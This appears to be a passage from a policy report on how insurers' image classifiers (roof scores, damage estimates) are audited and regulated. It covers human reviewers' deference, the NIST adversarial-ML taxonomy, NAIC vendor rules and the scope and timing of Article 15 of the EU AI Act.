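He also suggests that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged, changed or stopped a result. That is a low bar, because reviewers who almost always defer to the classifier could still produce one example among thousands of refusals. A stronger check compares the reviewers' decisions with the audit. If inspections show that 51% of flags are wrong and the reviewers overturn 2%, they are missing most of the errors. The insurer can also have reviewers record their own judgment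 before they see the score, and mix in files whose correct answer it already knows.

Even a careful reviewer would miss some errors if she saw only the image. She needs the date to tell that a picture is outdated, and the address and a map to tell that one shows the house next door.

### A vocabulary for attacks and rules for American insurers

General rules on AI cover some of these safeguards, though none sets an error rate. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is a voluntary shared vocabulary, not a rule. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks, which happen when the model is in use. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data a model learns from. For example, a dishonest repair shop might feed mislabelled photographs into an insurer's training data. An insurer can use the taxonomy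 as a checklist for a threat model, but it leaves out failures without an attacker, such as errors caused by winter shadows.

State regulators oversee American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it by early 2026, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In Carrier Management's overview, the bulletin is the general framework and the state notices on aerial images are applications of it. Insurers must not run models on bad data, must test and monitor them, and remain accountable for what they buy from vendors. Examiners can ask how often images lead to adverse actions and how the insurer handles disputes. An insurer that has never audited its flags could count these actions but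 could not say how many were mistaken.

Since March 2026, twelve states have been testing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for such examinations. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others as a separate questionnaire. As of the August meeting, the working group aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the pilot has expanded to machine learning, the broad category that includes image classifiers.

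The NAIC's work on vendors matters more for roof scores, since insurers usually buy them. Under the proposal of July 2026, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), vendors would be encouraged to join a shared registry. Those that did would have to:

- document each model's purpose, limitations, performance and validation, and how timely and representative their data are;
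- explain how consumers can see and correct their records;
- report material changes to a model or dataset;
- have a senior leader attest every year that their controls work.

Registration is voluntary, but a regulator could bar insurers from using a model if its vendor withheld information the regulator had requested. Insurers would still have to validate the model on their own customers' homes. This duty belongs with insurers because a vendor's national average can't show that specificity is 90% in one snowy county.

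Without the notice of changes, an insurer might not realize that a vendor's update has altered how a system behaves, which Imsirovic pointed out can happen even when the insurer has changed nothing. He also warned that a weakness at one provider can affect many insurers at once. For example, Nationwide and State Farm both use CAPE's software, so an owner whose roof it misclassifies might get the same wrong result from the next insurer she tries.

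The proposal has a large gap for the driver with the dented door. Its first phase covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance but not claims, so a vendor of damage estimates would have nothing to register.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to naming both failures. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in the environment where they operate. A separate paragraph on security calls for measures, "where appropriate", against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) compare the article with machine-learning research and find shortcomings in these provisions.

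The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't specify a norm, a perturbation budget or a worst-group figure. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the roof classifier's provider could declare 94.75% and the buyer would still not know that half of the classifier's flags were wrong.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and companies that follow the official ones are presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital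 products.

Article 15 binds only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to most of the classifiers discussed so far. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* has one entry for insurance, which covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that car and home insurance are not covered. A classifier that read a skin photograph to set the price of a life policy would be covered, but one that checked a photograph of a mole before a private health insurer paid for its removal probably would not be, because the draft treats claims management as a separate activity. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, so the examples could still change.

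Mills writes that the EU AI Act, "effective August 2026", classifies AI for insurance risk assessment as high-risk. This describes the insurance covered too broadly, and the date is outdated because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A private life insurer that puts a classifier into service before then has to comply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Classifiers need retraining as cameras and customers change, so whether the insurer has to comply will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.
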